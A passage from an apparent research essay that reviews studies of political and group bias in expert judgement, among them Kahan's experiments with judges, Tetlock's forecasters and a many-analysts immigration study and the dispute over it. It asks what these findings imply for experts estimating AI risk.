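Kahan could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the meaning of guns in American politics changed in the nearly nine years between the two experiments, or that numerate people amplify their side's position only under conditions that the later one did not reproduce. But he can no longer object that the samples were too small or unrepresentative, and a claim about how skilled people reason in general should hold for at least some of the five polarising subjects.

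### What the experiments leave standing

The effect of politics on accuracy has appeared in American, British and other samples, on subjects from guns to prayer rooms. The pandemic tables are the clearest exception. Where researchers found an effect, it ranged from 9 points in the representative sample to 19 in the study of refugees, and was larger in the original. No meta-analysis appears to combine these experiments and explain the differences.

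The amplification claim, that polarisation on subjects tied to identity grows with knowledge or numeracy, is in serious doubt. Its best-known experiment produced a result near the threshold of significance, and the largest independent replication found almost no effect. Cho, Cokely and colleagues (2024), in *Numeracy does not polarize climate change judgments*, argue that numerate people are simply more knowledgeable. But *When identity meets rationality*, a review in preprint, treats the claim as an established finding. When a literature survey repeats the claim, it is worth checking whether the survey takes the replications into account.

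For experts, the more important result may be that numeracy did not remove the effect of politics either, which agrees with what Stanovich and his colleagues found for intelligence.

Giving AI researchers the same table would not show whether this holds for them, because most would solve it, leaving few errors for politics to explain. The scatterplots that Ballarini and Sloman had to drop show the problem. Between 91% and 95% of the Brown students read the two political ones correctly. If half the students disliked the correct answer to the harder one, and they made all the mistakes on it, more than 80% of them would still have given that answer.

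A test for AI experts would need a task that they often get wrong and on which a quick reading favours one camp. One possibility is a safety evaluation in which a new model gives fewer dangerous answers than an older one but also received far fewer dangerous requests. The new model would look safer to an expert who compared raw counts, but might not to one who compared rates. The experimenter could vary which conclusion the correct reading supports, as Kahan did with crime. Experts would probably notice this flaw, since they routinely compare rates, so the experimenter would need a subtler one, for example in how the evaluators selected the requests.

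## Experiments with judges, economists and other professionals

Researchers have given similar problems to judges, aid officials, local politicians, economists and scientists, but apparently not to AI experts. The judges' politics made no detectable difference to their rulings. In the other four groups, people's politics or prior opinions affected their answers.

### Judges reading statutes

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, asked 1,554 Americans to imagine that they were judges and to rule on two invented cases. The participants were 253 real judges, drawn in roughly equal numbers from state trial and appeal courts, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The researchers measured worldviews with four short statements, which they left until the end to avoid prompting participants to think politically about the cases.

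In the first case, a law forbade leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a stretch of desert on the Mexican border, and participants had to decide whether that broke the law. Half read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who planned to drink it while building a fence to keep such people out.

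In the second case, a police officer had passed on confidential information from an investigation. The law made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on doing so, and the officer said he had not known about the ban. That was a defence only if "knowingly" applied to the ban itself and not just to the facts of what he did. In one version, he had warned a centre that gave advice on abortion services that an anti-abortion activist had applied for a job there under false pretences. In the other, he had warned a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives to abortion that an abortion-rights activist had done the same.

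The wording of the statutes did not settle either case, and the researchers, a group of lawyers and one judge, thought the parties' identity was legally irrelevant. Members of the public ruled as if it mattered. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. As with the film of the demonstration, some of this difference could come from honest expectations about whether migrants would scatter the empty containers.

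In the police officer's case, Kahan and colleagues expected the sharpest conflict to be between the other two worldviews, which disagree about abortion. The table shows what share of each group ruled that he had broken the law.

| Participants | Worldview | He warned the abortion-advice centre | He warned the anti-abortion centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Egalitarian individualist | 52% | 60% |
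| Public | Hierarchical communitarian | 53% | 39% |
| Law students | Egalitarian individualist | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | Hierarchical communitarian | 78% | 63% |
| Lawyers | Egalitarian individualist | 88% | 95% |
| Lawyers | Hierarchical communitarian | 83% | 82% |

The law students split along the same lines as the public, while lawyers of both worldviews mostly convicted the officer in both versions. As with the lawyers, clear majorities of the judges ruled against the officer and in favour of the people who had left the water, whichever version they read.

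The researchers then estimated how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their worldview than when it conflicted with it. Averaged over the two cases, the difference was 22 percentage points for the public, 12 for law students, 2 for lawyers and −5 for judges. The judges leaned slightly against their own side, most likely by chance. The margin of error was 6 points for the public and 12 to 14 for the other groups. The students' result is therefore consistent with anything from no bias to as much bias as the public showed, although Kahan and colleagues think the students were most likely about half as biased.

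In the Cultural Cognition Project's blog post about the study, *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, Kahan wrote that the judges had received "a cultural-cognition clean bill of health". That is a little generous, because the margin of error allows a bias of up to 7 points. The researchers also calculated that the judges' results were 20 times as likely if judges have no bias as if they have a 10-point bias. But the estimate was in the opposite direction from the expected bias, and if it had been exactly zero, with the same margin of error, the factor would have been about 4. The study is strong evidence that judges are much less biased than the public on problems like these, but only moderate evidence that they have no bias at all.

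When Kahan and colleagues asked judges about the dangers of climate change and of legalising marijuana, judges with different worldviews gave different answers, much as members of the public did. The researchers conclude that legal training protects people from identity-protective cognition only when they are reasoning about law. The evidence about legal reasoning is stronger, because it comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed a politically charged detail of the legal problems at random. The questions about climate and marijuana were an ordinary survey, which cannot separate the effect of group loyalty from that of prior beliefs, so the answers do not show that the judges would misread evidence on climate change.

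Kahan and his co-authors explain the judges' resistance by drawing on Howard Margolis, who studied how experts perceive risk, and the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. On this view, much professional judgement is pattern recognition. An experienced chess player sees that a position resembles others that turned out well, and a doctor must form a few plausible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms before she knows which tests to order. Llewellyn called the lawyer's version "situation sense". A judge who reads about the police officer recognises a familiar puzzle about ignorance of the law, which draws her attention away from the abortion dispute.

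General reasoning ability would be a simpler explanation. An earlier sample of judges averaged 1.23 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, against about 0.65 for the public. Kahan and his co-authors reject this explanation because they accept the claim that better reasoning amplifies the effect of politics. Failed replications of the table experiment have since put that claim in doubt. But numeracy did not remove the effect of politics in those experiments, so something more specific than being good at reasoning probably helped the judges.

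Legal training also pointed clearly in one direction on both problems. Real courts hear many cases that divide lawyers, since parties are less likely to go to trial when everybody can predict the result. An older experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci suggests that judges' politics may matter more when the law leaves more room. They gave judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' political views did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did predict whether they treated it as decisive in judging whether the death penalty is constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reply that constitutional questions legitimately call for value judgements, so this need not be bias.

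### Aid officials and councillors reading tables

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, adapted the gun-control table experiment for 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of the British government department then responsible for foreign aid. Both employers require their staff to be impartial. Some participants saw the table about skin cream, and the rest saw the same numbers presented as data on whether the incomes of the poorest 40% rose or fell in places that had increased the minimum wage. Later in the survey, participants placed themselves on a ten-point scale, from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences as an incentive.

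On the skin-cream table, 65% chose the right answer. On the minimum-wage table only 45% did, fewer than guessing would produce. Banuri and colleagues attribute the drop to ideology, but the minimum-wage story was also harder to follow. Participants had to read about a decentralisation reform, natural barriers between regions and the movement of capital before they reached the numbers, and some may have given up on the arithmetic.

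The answers to the question about equality are better evidence. When the figures showed that a higher minimum wage had hurt the poor, the people most in favour of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral people to read them correctly. When the figures showed that it had helped, the people most in favour of income differences were 7.2 points less likely than neutral people to do so. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of roughly 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the scale. On the skin-cream table, these opinions made no difference.

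Staff with economics degrees read both tables more accurately, but their drop in accuracy from the skin-cream table to the minimum-wage table was not significantly smaller. Staff who worked on poverty did no better than others. Expertise in the subject therefore offered little visible protection against bias, even on a problem that had a definite right answer and was of a kind economists learn to solve.

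Discussion may have improved accuracy. At a retreat, 81 economists from the British department answered one version of the survey alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon, and their accuracy on the tables rose by 12%. Because the economists were seeing the same table for the second time, Banuri and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from discussion.

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar result for Danish city councillors. The researchers surveyed 954 of them, 39% of all those in office, and later put the same questions to 1,006 citizens. Councillors decide whether private companies or the municipality should run services such as child care and care for the elderly, and they disagree strongly about it. The researchers showed them invented performance figures for two suppliers and asked which did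 better. Some saw the suppliers labelled A and B, and others saw one labelled public and the other private. When they saw the public and private labels, councillors tended to misread figures that went against their views on privatisation.

Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the influence of prior attitudes to fade as the evidence accumulated. In a further experiment, they varied the amount of information while keeping the two suppliers' relative performance the same, and prior attitudes had more influence on councillors who received more information. Citizens responded in largely the same way. One explanation is that councillors put more effort into resisting unwelcome evidence when there is more of it. Another is that longer tables are harder to read, so more people fall back on their existing beliefs. In either case, the organiser of an expert panel cannot assume that giving members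 more evidence will help them agree.

In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, write that they still believe unambiguous evidence wins politicians over if it continues for long enough, because few could otherwise keep their credibility with voters. Their experiments did not test this. Christensen and Moynihan point out that people, including politicians, may also play down the importance of information that does not support the conclusion they want. The tables could not reveal this kind of resistance, because a councillor could read the figures correctly and then decide that cost matters more than performance.

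The experiments on aid staff and councillors measured opinions about inequality and privatisation, so strictly they show only myside bias. Councillors have parties to please, and aid staff have colleagues who may share their outlook, but neither experiment separated the effect of a person's own opinion from the effect of a group's expectations.

### Economists and scientists judging claims

Economists' disagreements look more like the AI risk debate. Economics has recognised schools, and members of one school often think little of the others. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements on subjects such as fairness, globalisation and the methods of economics. Most of the statements came from prominent mainstream economists. The researchers randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream author or to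 one further from the mainstream, such as a Marxist, and showed a third group the statements without an author.

Economists agreed less with a statement when they thought it came from outside the mainstream. Average agreement on a five-point scale fell by 0.26 points from 3.6, or about 7%. It fell by 0.41 points, or about 11%, when no author was named. Changing the author lowered agreement on 12 of the 15 statements, and removing the author lowered it on all 15. Yet 82% of the economists said that one should reject a claim based only on its substance.

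These results suggest that economists gave credit for a famous name, but less if it belonged to an outsider. They did not treat outsiders worse than anonymous authors. That comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers told the third group that they had withheld the names so that people would judge the content alone, which may have made that group more critical.

Readers may also have good reasons to consider an author's reputation, as Javdani and Chang accept. They argue that if mainstream authors were simply more reliable, economists of all political views should react to the change of author in about the same way. Instead, agreement fell by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right. Removing the author's name had a similar effect across the political spectrum. Their 2019 working paper, *Who Said or What Said?*, also reported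 that changing or removing the author's name affected specialists in the relevant area about as much as other economists.

The test rules out that all economists had the same fair estimate of each author's reliability, but it does not show that their different estimates were unfair. Like the two toxicologists who came to disagree about a laboratory, economists on the left and right may have learned to trust different authors through honest updating. Economists on the right also agreed less with the statements, even when all the authors were mainstream. Javdani and Chang treat this as a sign of ideological bias, but it may only mean that those economists held different opinions.

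Their paper does contain an example of the social pressure that identity protection requires. The economist David Card found that raising the minimum wage had little effect on employment, and later stopped working on the subject. In a 2006 interview, he said one reason was that "it cost me a lot of friends", some of whom felt that he had betrayed economics. This is one person's account, but it shows that a specialist can lose friends in the field over a factual finding.

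The psychologist Jonathan Koehler studied bias among scientists in 1993. For one study, he got participants' addresses from organisations of parapsychologists, who study abilities such as telepathy, and organisations of sceptics, as Ersby (2013) explains in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. The two sides knew each other well, which makes this the closest of these studies to the camps in AI risk. Scientists on both sides rated research reports as better in quality when the reports agreed with their position. Koehler found the same tendency in a separate laboratory experiment with 297 advanced science students. In both studies, it was stronger in general judgements, such as how relevant or sound a report was, than in specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

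Koehler argued that such a pattern can be defensible, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect a mistake. The study therefore cannot distinguish loyalty to the sceptical movement from a well-founded belief that telepathy does not exist. It does suggest that an expert asked whether a safety evaluation sampled its test questions properly may give a less partisan answer than one asked whether the evaluation is good overall.

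### What protected the judges

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust experts' intuitions. Daniel Kahneman was best known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for sound intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

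Chess satisfies both conditions, but law is a less obvious case. A judge may wait a year for an appeal court to tell her that she misread a statute, and most of her decisions never go to appeal. But she gets other feedback throughout her career. Teachers marked her exam answers when she was a student, and as a lawyer she saw which arguments persuaded courts. From this feedback she learns what other trained lawyers would conclude, which is close to what it means to read a statute correctly. The students' intermediate results would fit this explanation if a larger sample confirmed them.

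Economists who judge a dense statement about fairness get no prompt feedback on their judgments. Aid officials don't get it on policy either, because the effects of a minimum wage, for example, take years to appear and remain disputed when they do. Councillors learn at elections whether voters are pleased, but voters may be pleased for the wrong reasons.

Feedback alone does not explain why aid officials misread a table that has one right answer. Those with economics degrees had surely learned to compare proportions and been corrected when they failed. But they were answering a 30- to 40-minute online survey, and more than a third of participants got even the skin-cream table wrong. Many probably did not treat it as professional analysis, whereas a judge asked to interpret a statute can hardly miss that the question is a legal one. This agrees with Stanovich and his colleagues' conclusion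 from laboratory tasks that intelligent people set their opinions aside when prompted to.

The experiments also differed in what the researchers varied. Kahan and his co-authors changed a party's politics, which lawyers are explicitly taught to ignore when reading a statute. Koehler, like Javdani and Chang, changed details that a reasonable expert might use. Scientists are not taught to ignore the plausibility of a result, and most researchers pay some attention to who wrote a paper, although the economists insisted that only substance counts. Some of the difference between judges and the other professionals may therefore reflect the experiments rather than the professions.

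All of these explanations came after the results, and the groups differ in many other ways, including their countries, their incentives and the kind of answer they had to give. Kahneman and Klein were also writing about whether intuition is accurate, which is a different question from whether it resists group loyalty. A clear professional standard probably leaves less room for loyalty, but nobody has tested this by giving one profession some tasks with a clear standard and some without.

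### From statutes to an AI catastrophe

Kahan and colleagues suggest that their findings extend beyond the law. Critics of climate science often say that climate scientists are protecting a political identity, and the researchers think the judges' results give some reason to doubt this. They add that "Discount does not mean dismiss" and that a study of the scientists themselves would be stronger evidence. They also insist that experiments on the public show nothing about how experts reason in their own field. By the same reasoning, generalising from judges to climate scientists needs some justification, and generalising to people who estimate the risks of AI needs more.

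Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has few of the features that may have helped the judges. Experts do not agree on a method. Some reason from analogies with earlier technologies, some from arguments about how advanced systems would pursue goals, and some multiply the probabilities of separate steps. They also have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Among the tasks in these experiments, the most similar seems to be the one in which economists judged broad statements with no agreed answer.

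AI researchers do get one kind of feedback, from each other. Peer feedback works in law because people of every political outlook go through the same training and answer to the same courts. But if safety researchers hear mostly from other safety researchers, or engineers from other engineers, years of feedback may teach them to predict what their own camp will say. Their judgements would become quick, confident and consistent, and may feel to them exactly like expertise.

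AI researchers, however, get prompt and often unwelcome feedback about what AI systems can do. An engineer who says that the next model will fail at a certain programming task may find out within months that she was wrong, and results on standard tests are public, so colleagues in every camp can see her mistake. Few economists or judges are corrected as regularly. Experts who have learned how fast capabilities improve, and which kinds of test result hold up in practice, may have acquired something like situation sense for part of the question of AI risk.

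If feedback protects experts from group influence, it should protect them most on questions similar to ones they have already seen answered. Two researchers can both correctly predict that next year's model will complete a week's work without supervision, yet disagree about whether that makes a catastrophe more likely. They have had feedback on the first kind of judgement but not on the second. In a risk model that divides a scenario into steps, we would therefore expect little group influence on whether a model can write working malware. We would expect much more on whether people could regain control of an escaped system.

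None of these studies tested this inference, but an experiment modelled on the water-container case could begin to. Researchers would give AI experts a written scale of incident severity and a description of one incident to classify. Half would read that the system came from a company their camp admires, and half that it came from one their camp distrusts. The scale would have to define severity only by what happened, so that the company's record could not legitimately affect the answer. If the two groups classified the incident similarly, that would support using written definitions wherever a risk model allows them, but it would not show how the same experts behave when there is no definition to apply.

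## Records of expert work: research teams and political forecasters

Experiments on professionals mostly use short, invented problems, and bias could be smaller or larger in real work. People spend weeks on an analysis and put their names to it, which should make them careful. But they also make dozens of small choices that nobody checks, and any of these could bias the result.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

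In a many-analysts study, independent research teams answer the same question with the same data, so differences between their answers must come from the analysts. In an early example, 29 teams tested whether football referees were biased against players with darker skin. Their estimates ranged from a modest bias in favor of these players to a strong bias against them.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger study in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes such as health care, pensions and unemployment benefits. Each team received survey data on these attitudes and immigration figures for 31 countries. The teams first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then designed the analysis they thought best and submitted their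 plan before running it. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, which removed the usual reward for a striking finding.

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. With the teams weighted equally, a little more than half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were clearly negative, and 17% were clearly positive. The teams also stated 89 conclusions in words, because some drew separate conclusions from two measures of immigration. They rejected the claim that immigration reduces support in 54 of these, accepted it in 23, and said the data could not settle it in 12. No team chose to change its models after seeing everyone else's results, though some had to correct coding mistakes that the organisers had found.

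To explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include. The main ones explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The team members' characteristics, including their expertise and attitudes to immigration, explained at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained, and Breznau and colleagues attributed it to countless small decisions that differ from one analyst to the next. If they are right, averaging many analysts' results would remove much of the scatter, because little of it comes from the analysts' opinions.

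### Researchers' views on immigration

The economist George Borjas suspected that the project had missed an effect of ideology, and he reanalysed the data with Breznau. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, point out that the original analysis controlled for the teams' choice of statistical model. If ideology affects results through the models that researchers choose, controlling for the models will hide that effect.

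Before seeing the data, each researcher rated how immigration laws should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members had chosen 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member had chosen 1 or 2. In the table, a positive estimate means that more immigration goes with more support for social programmes, and the peer ratings are in standard deviations from the average.

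| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Estimates that were significant and in the lowest tenth | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Estimates that were significant and in the highest tenth | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average peer rating | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The averages differ little, but when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skill, experience and size, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031, p = 0.008). That is about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates, which were −0.071 and 0.052. Borjas and Breznau read the estimates as percentage points of public support, so 0.05 would mean that five more people in a hundred support social programmes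 for each extra percentage point of immigrants. However, the 2022 paper describes the same estimates as standardised, so it is safer to judge the gap's size by comparing it with the overall spread.

They traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by the number arriving
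- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of people by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

None of these mattered much alone. The teams used 58 combinations of them, and Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate each combination produced. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Differences in these averages accounted for 68% of the gap.

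That figure is probably too high. With 71 teams and 58 combinations, some combinations must have had very few users. When only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's own result, so the calculation partly explains the teams' results by the results themselves.

Four or five other participants rated each model from a written description, without seeing its results. Moderate teams received the best ratings. After the same adjustments, pro-immigration teams scored 0.65 standard deviations below them and anti-immigration teams 0.44 below, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Borjas and Breznau suggest that teams with strong views chose weaker designs. They also accept that the reviewers may have rewarded conventional models of the kind that reproduced the original null result, and that an unconventional model could be closer to the truth. Pro-immigration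 teams received the lowest ratings despite having the most statistical experience.

The researchers in the study had also said beforehand whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes. Borjas and Breznau (2026) report in *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that these expectations were almost unrelated to the researchers' views on immigration law (a correlation of −0.08) and did not predict their estimates. If the association with ideology is real, then what researchers wanted mattered more than what they expected, and honest reliance on prior beliefs about the question would not explain it.

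Borjas and Breznau suggest that analysts may stop looking once they have a result that makes an appealing story, which could happen without anyone cheating. This resembles checking only unwelcome evidence, and an experiment supports the idea that people search unevenly. In a programming test for research jobs at an international organisation, candidates were almost 20% more likely to notice a simple coding error when it led to an unexpected result. The experiment tested surprise rather than ideology, but an analyst who finds congenial results unsurprising would be more likely to miss errors that favour their views.

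### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but concluded that the association was a statistical artefact. They object mainly to how the regression adjusts for academic discipline. It gives each type of disciplinary background its own baseline, so it compares teams only with others of the same type. If only one team combines a psychologist with an economist, its baseline will absorb its average result. The team will then have no influence on the estimated effect of ideology, even if it contradicts the association by favouring immigration and finding a strongly negative effect.

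According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this happened to four teams with 80 estimates between them, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected what they call a coding error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero when they used the weights and the measure of results from the 2022 paper. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes a more extensive check from their comment, in which ideology had a significant effect in only three of 84 versions of the analysis. Those three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

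Auspurg and Brüderl also question why the adjustment for discipline matters so much. Borjas and Breznau's supplement shows that, with no adjustments and each team weighted equally, the gap was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, which is not significant. Adjusting for discipline alone doubled it to 0.10. Adjustments usually shrink an association, but one that enlarges it can be correct. For instance, the disciplines whose members most favour immigration might also teach methods that tend to give low estimates, so that the two effects cancel out in the raw data. Auspurg and Brüderl object that Borjas and Breznau give no reason to expect this.

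Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. Another version of the reply, by Breznau and Borjas (2026), adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, which Breznau and Borjas take as a sign of possible bias. The critics would have the same record if they had chosen studies that already looked doubtful, and the record has no bearing on whether the regression ignored four teams.

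The supplement contains a more relevant defence. Borjas and Breznau tried two other ways of classifying disciplines, and the gap remained under both. The first gave every combination of disciplines its own category, 28 in all, which does not answer the objection because finer categories are likely to leave more teams without a comparison. The second used only the lead researcher's discipline, which should leave fewer teams without a comparison. The gap was still 0.068, with a standard error of 0.028, which counts slightly in their favour.

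Borjas and Breznau also ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Each count depends on which versions the researchers thought reasonable, which is why this one seems to contradict the critics' 81 out of 84. All the versions use the same 71 teams, so running hundreds of them adds no new evidence about researchers.

Only nine of those teams were anti-immigration, which limits what the data can show. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the true gap could be slightly below zero or larger than the one Borjas and Breznau reported. The project therefore provides weak evidence of ideological bias and no good evidence that bias is absent. The difference in peer ratings between moderate and pro-immigration teams appears in the raw averages, so it does not depend on the disputed adjustment,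 but the reviewers' preference for conventional work could explain it.

A commenter on the blog post raises a more basic doubt. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, while many academics on the left hope it will strengthen that support. If so, it isn't clear which result a researcher who wants relaxed immigration laws would want.

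Even taken at face value, the bias had a small average effect, though the extremes stood out, Breznau and Borjas write in an article for *City Journal*. A handful of extreme results would barely affect the median of all 71 teams, but someone who relied on a single team could be badly misled if its result was one of them. Breznau and Borjas add that a consensus can also be biased when most researchers lean the same way, as these researchers did.

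Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) looked for bias in published economics. They predicted economists' political leanings from their writing and compared these leanings with the economists' estimates of quantities such as the effect of the minimum wage on jobs. Economists predicted to be liberal tended to report estimates that support government intervention, and those predicted to be conservative tended to report estimates that support leaving markets alone. This evidence comes from economists' ordinary work rather than an organised exercise, but economists choose their own topics and data, and may form their political views partly from what they find. Jelveh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other explanation for the correlation.

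People who build AI risk models face choices much like those of the 73 teams. For example, they must decide which past incidents resemble the scenario and how far back to look. Each choice may be defensible, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might see nothing wrong. One remedy is to have members of different camps build the model separately, using the same expert answers, before anyone sees the total.

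### Political experts and failed forecasts

Forecasts, unlike statistical models of immigration, can eventually be checked against what happened, so researchers can see how experts behave when events prove them wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). These experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities for outcomes such as whether a government would keep power or whether a country's economy would grow faster, slower or at about the same rate.

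On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Accuracy depended little on whether an expert was on the left or the right, or was generally optimistic or pessimistic about the world.

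The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Hedgehogs, who explained events with a single theory and applied it confidently to new cases, were less accurate than foxes, who combined several explanations and qualified their conclusions. Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own field. They seem to have used their knowledge mainly to build a more convincing case for what their theory already implied.

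Experts whom the media consulted more often also tended to be less accurate and more overconfident. Journalists may prefer guests who make bold predictions. Experts who appear regularly may also learn to be bold, or find it harder to retract what they have said in public. Tetlock's data do not separate these explanations, though the second would fit Little and Nunnari's earlier finding that having to argue for a side affects how people read information.

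The scoring may have been unfair to hedgehogs. They often predicted dramatic change, and someone who warns of rare disasters may reasonably accept many false alarms to catch a real one. Tetlock adjusted the scores in several ways to allow for this, and the gap between the two groups shrank but did not disappear.

Tetlock also tested how the experts changed their minds. Before anyone knew whether events would support their views, he asked each expert how likely their view of a situation was to be correct, how likely a certain outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely the outcome was if a rival view was correct. The ratio of the last two answers, the likelihood ratio, measures how much weight the expert thought the evidence deserved.

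Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a ruling party is stable, which gives odds of 4:1. She says that the party has a 90% chance of surviving the next five years if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. The party falls within the five years. Her figures gave that outcome a 10% chance on her view and a 70% chance on theirs, a likelihood ratio of 1:7. Her odds should therefore drop from 4:1 to 4:7, a probability of about 36%. If she says that she is still 70% sure, she can't justify that by her prior belief, because the calculation already includes it.

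Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed, especially hedgehogs, often changed their beliefs much less than their own earlier answers required. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded were more willing to take credit and update in favour of their theory.

The experts who had been wrong gave several kinds of excuse. Some said that an unforeseeable shock had upset the conditions their forecast depended on. Some said they had been almost right. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that they had only got the timing wrong, or that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much. Others thought they had made the right mistake, because overestimating Soviet strength was safer than underestimating it.

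Any of these excuses may be true, and the coup might have succeeded. But the experts used them selectively, which suggests bias. Those who had forecast correctly seldom said that they had only just been right or had been lucky with the timing, although this must sometimes be true.

People in the AI debate could make the same excuses. A researcher who predicted a disaster by a certain year could say that it had only been delayed, and one who predicted that progress would stall could blame an unforeseeable breakthrough. If each had written down in advance what they expected to see if they were right and if their opponents were right, it would be harder to argue afterwards that the evidence was irrelevant. This only works for questions that resolve soon enough to be useful, which excludes human extinction.

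Tetlock's study is good evidence of myside bias in experts' professional judgements, but weaker evidence about the role of identity. A hedgehog may be defending her own theory, like the first of the two geologists, or her school's position, like the second. The likelihood ratios she gave in advance show that she updated too little by her own standards, but not why. Tetlock later organised forecasting tournaments, where accuracy brings status.

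### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists judge how dangerous a chemical is to people mostly by extrapolating from animal tests, and their employers have very different interests in the answer. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the American Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992) and found that those in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than academic and government toxicologists did. Slovic and other colleagues later reported differences by employer among British toxicologists too.

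The differences arose within a single profession, whose members had similar training and read the same journals. Kraus and her colleagues also found that toxicologists were sharply divided on how well animal studies predict effects in humans. The experiments on judges and other professionals suggest that other influences can affect judgments when there is no agreed standard. If the profession has not agreed on how to extrapolate from animals to humans, a toxicologist can reach a reassuring or an alarming conclusion without breaking any rule.

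At least three explanations fit the survey's results for industry toxicologists. The first is selection. A toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are safe at ordinary doses will be happier working for a manufacturer than one who thinks those chemicals are poisoning the public, and the manufacturer may be happier to hire her. Her opinion would then have come before the job. The second is incentive. She may say what her employer wants to hear because her salary and promotion may depend on her conclusions. The third is identity, since she spends her days with colleagues who respect one another's work and see critics of the industry as ignorant or hostile.

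Industry and government toxicologists may also be generalising honestly from different evidence. Industry toxicologists may mostly see data on products that passed safety tests, while government toxicologists may mostly see the products that caused trouble.

Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people over time. If selection is the cause, future industry toxicologists should already differ from their classmates before they apply for jobs. If incentives are the cause, opinions should shift after a change of employer and may drift back after retirement, when the salary stops. If identity is the cause, opinions should persist after the salary stops if the friendships continue. A survey that questions each person once shows only the combined result.

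All of these explanations could apply to AI researchers too. If employees of AI companies gave lower risk estimates than other researchers, or staff of safety organisations gave higher ones, the difference would not show that loyalty had influenced the estimates.

These records can reveal bias in real work, which experiments with invented problems cannot, but nobody assigned the experts their ideology, theory or employer at random. Borjas and Breznau make this point about their own study. Asking the same AI researchers the same question every year, including those who change jobs, would better identify the cause. If a researcher's estimate changed only after she moved from a company to a safety organisation, it would be less likely that her earlier opinion had led to the move. But she may have started to worry before the move and left because of it, so the survey would need to ask her before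 she began looking for another job.

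## Surveys and text analyses of the AI risk debate

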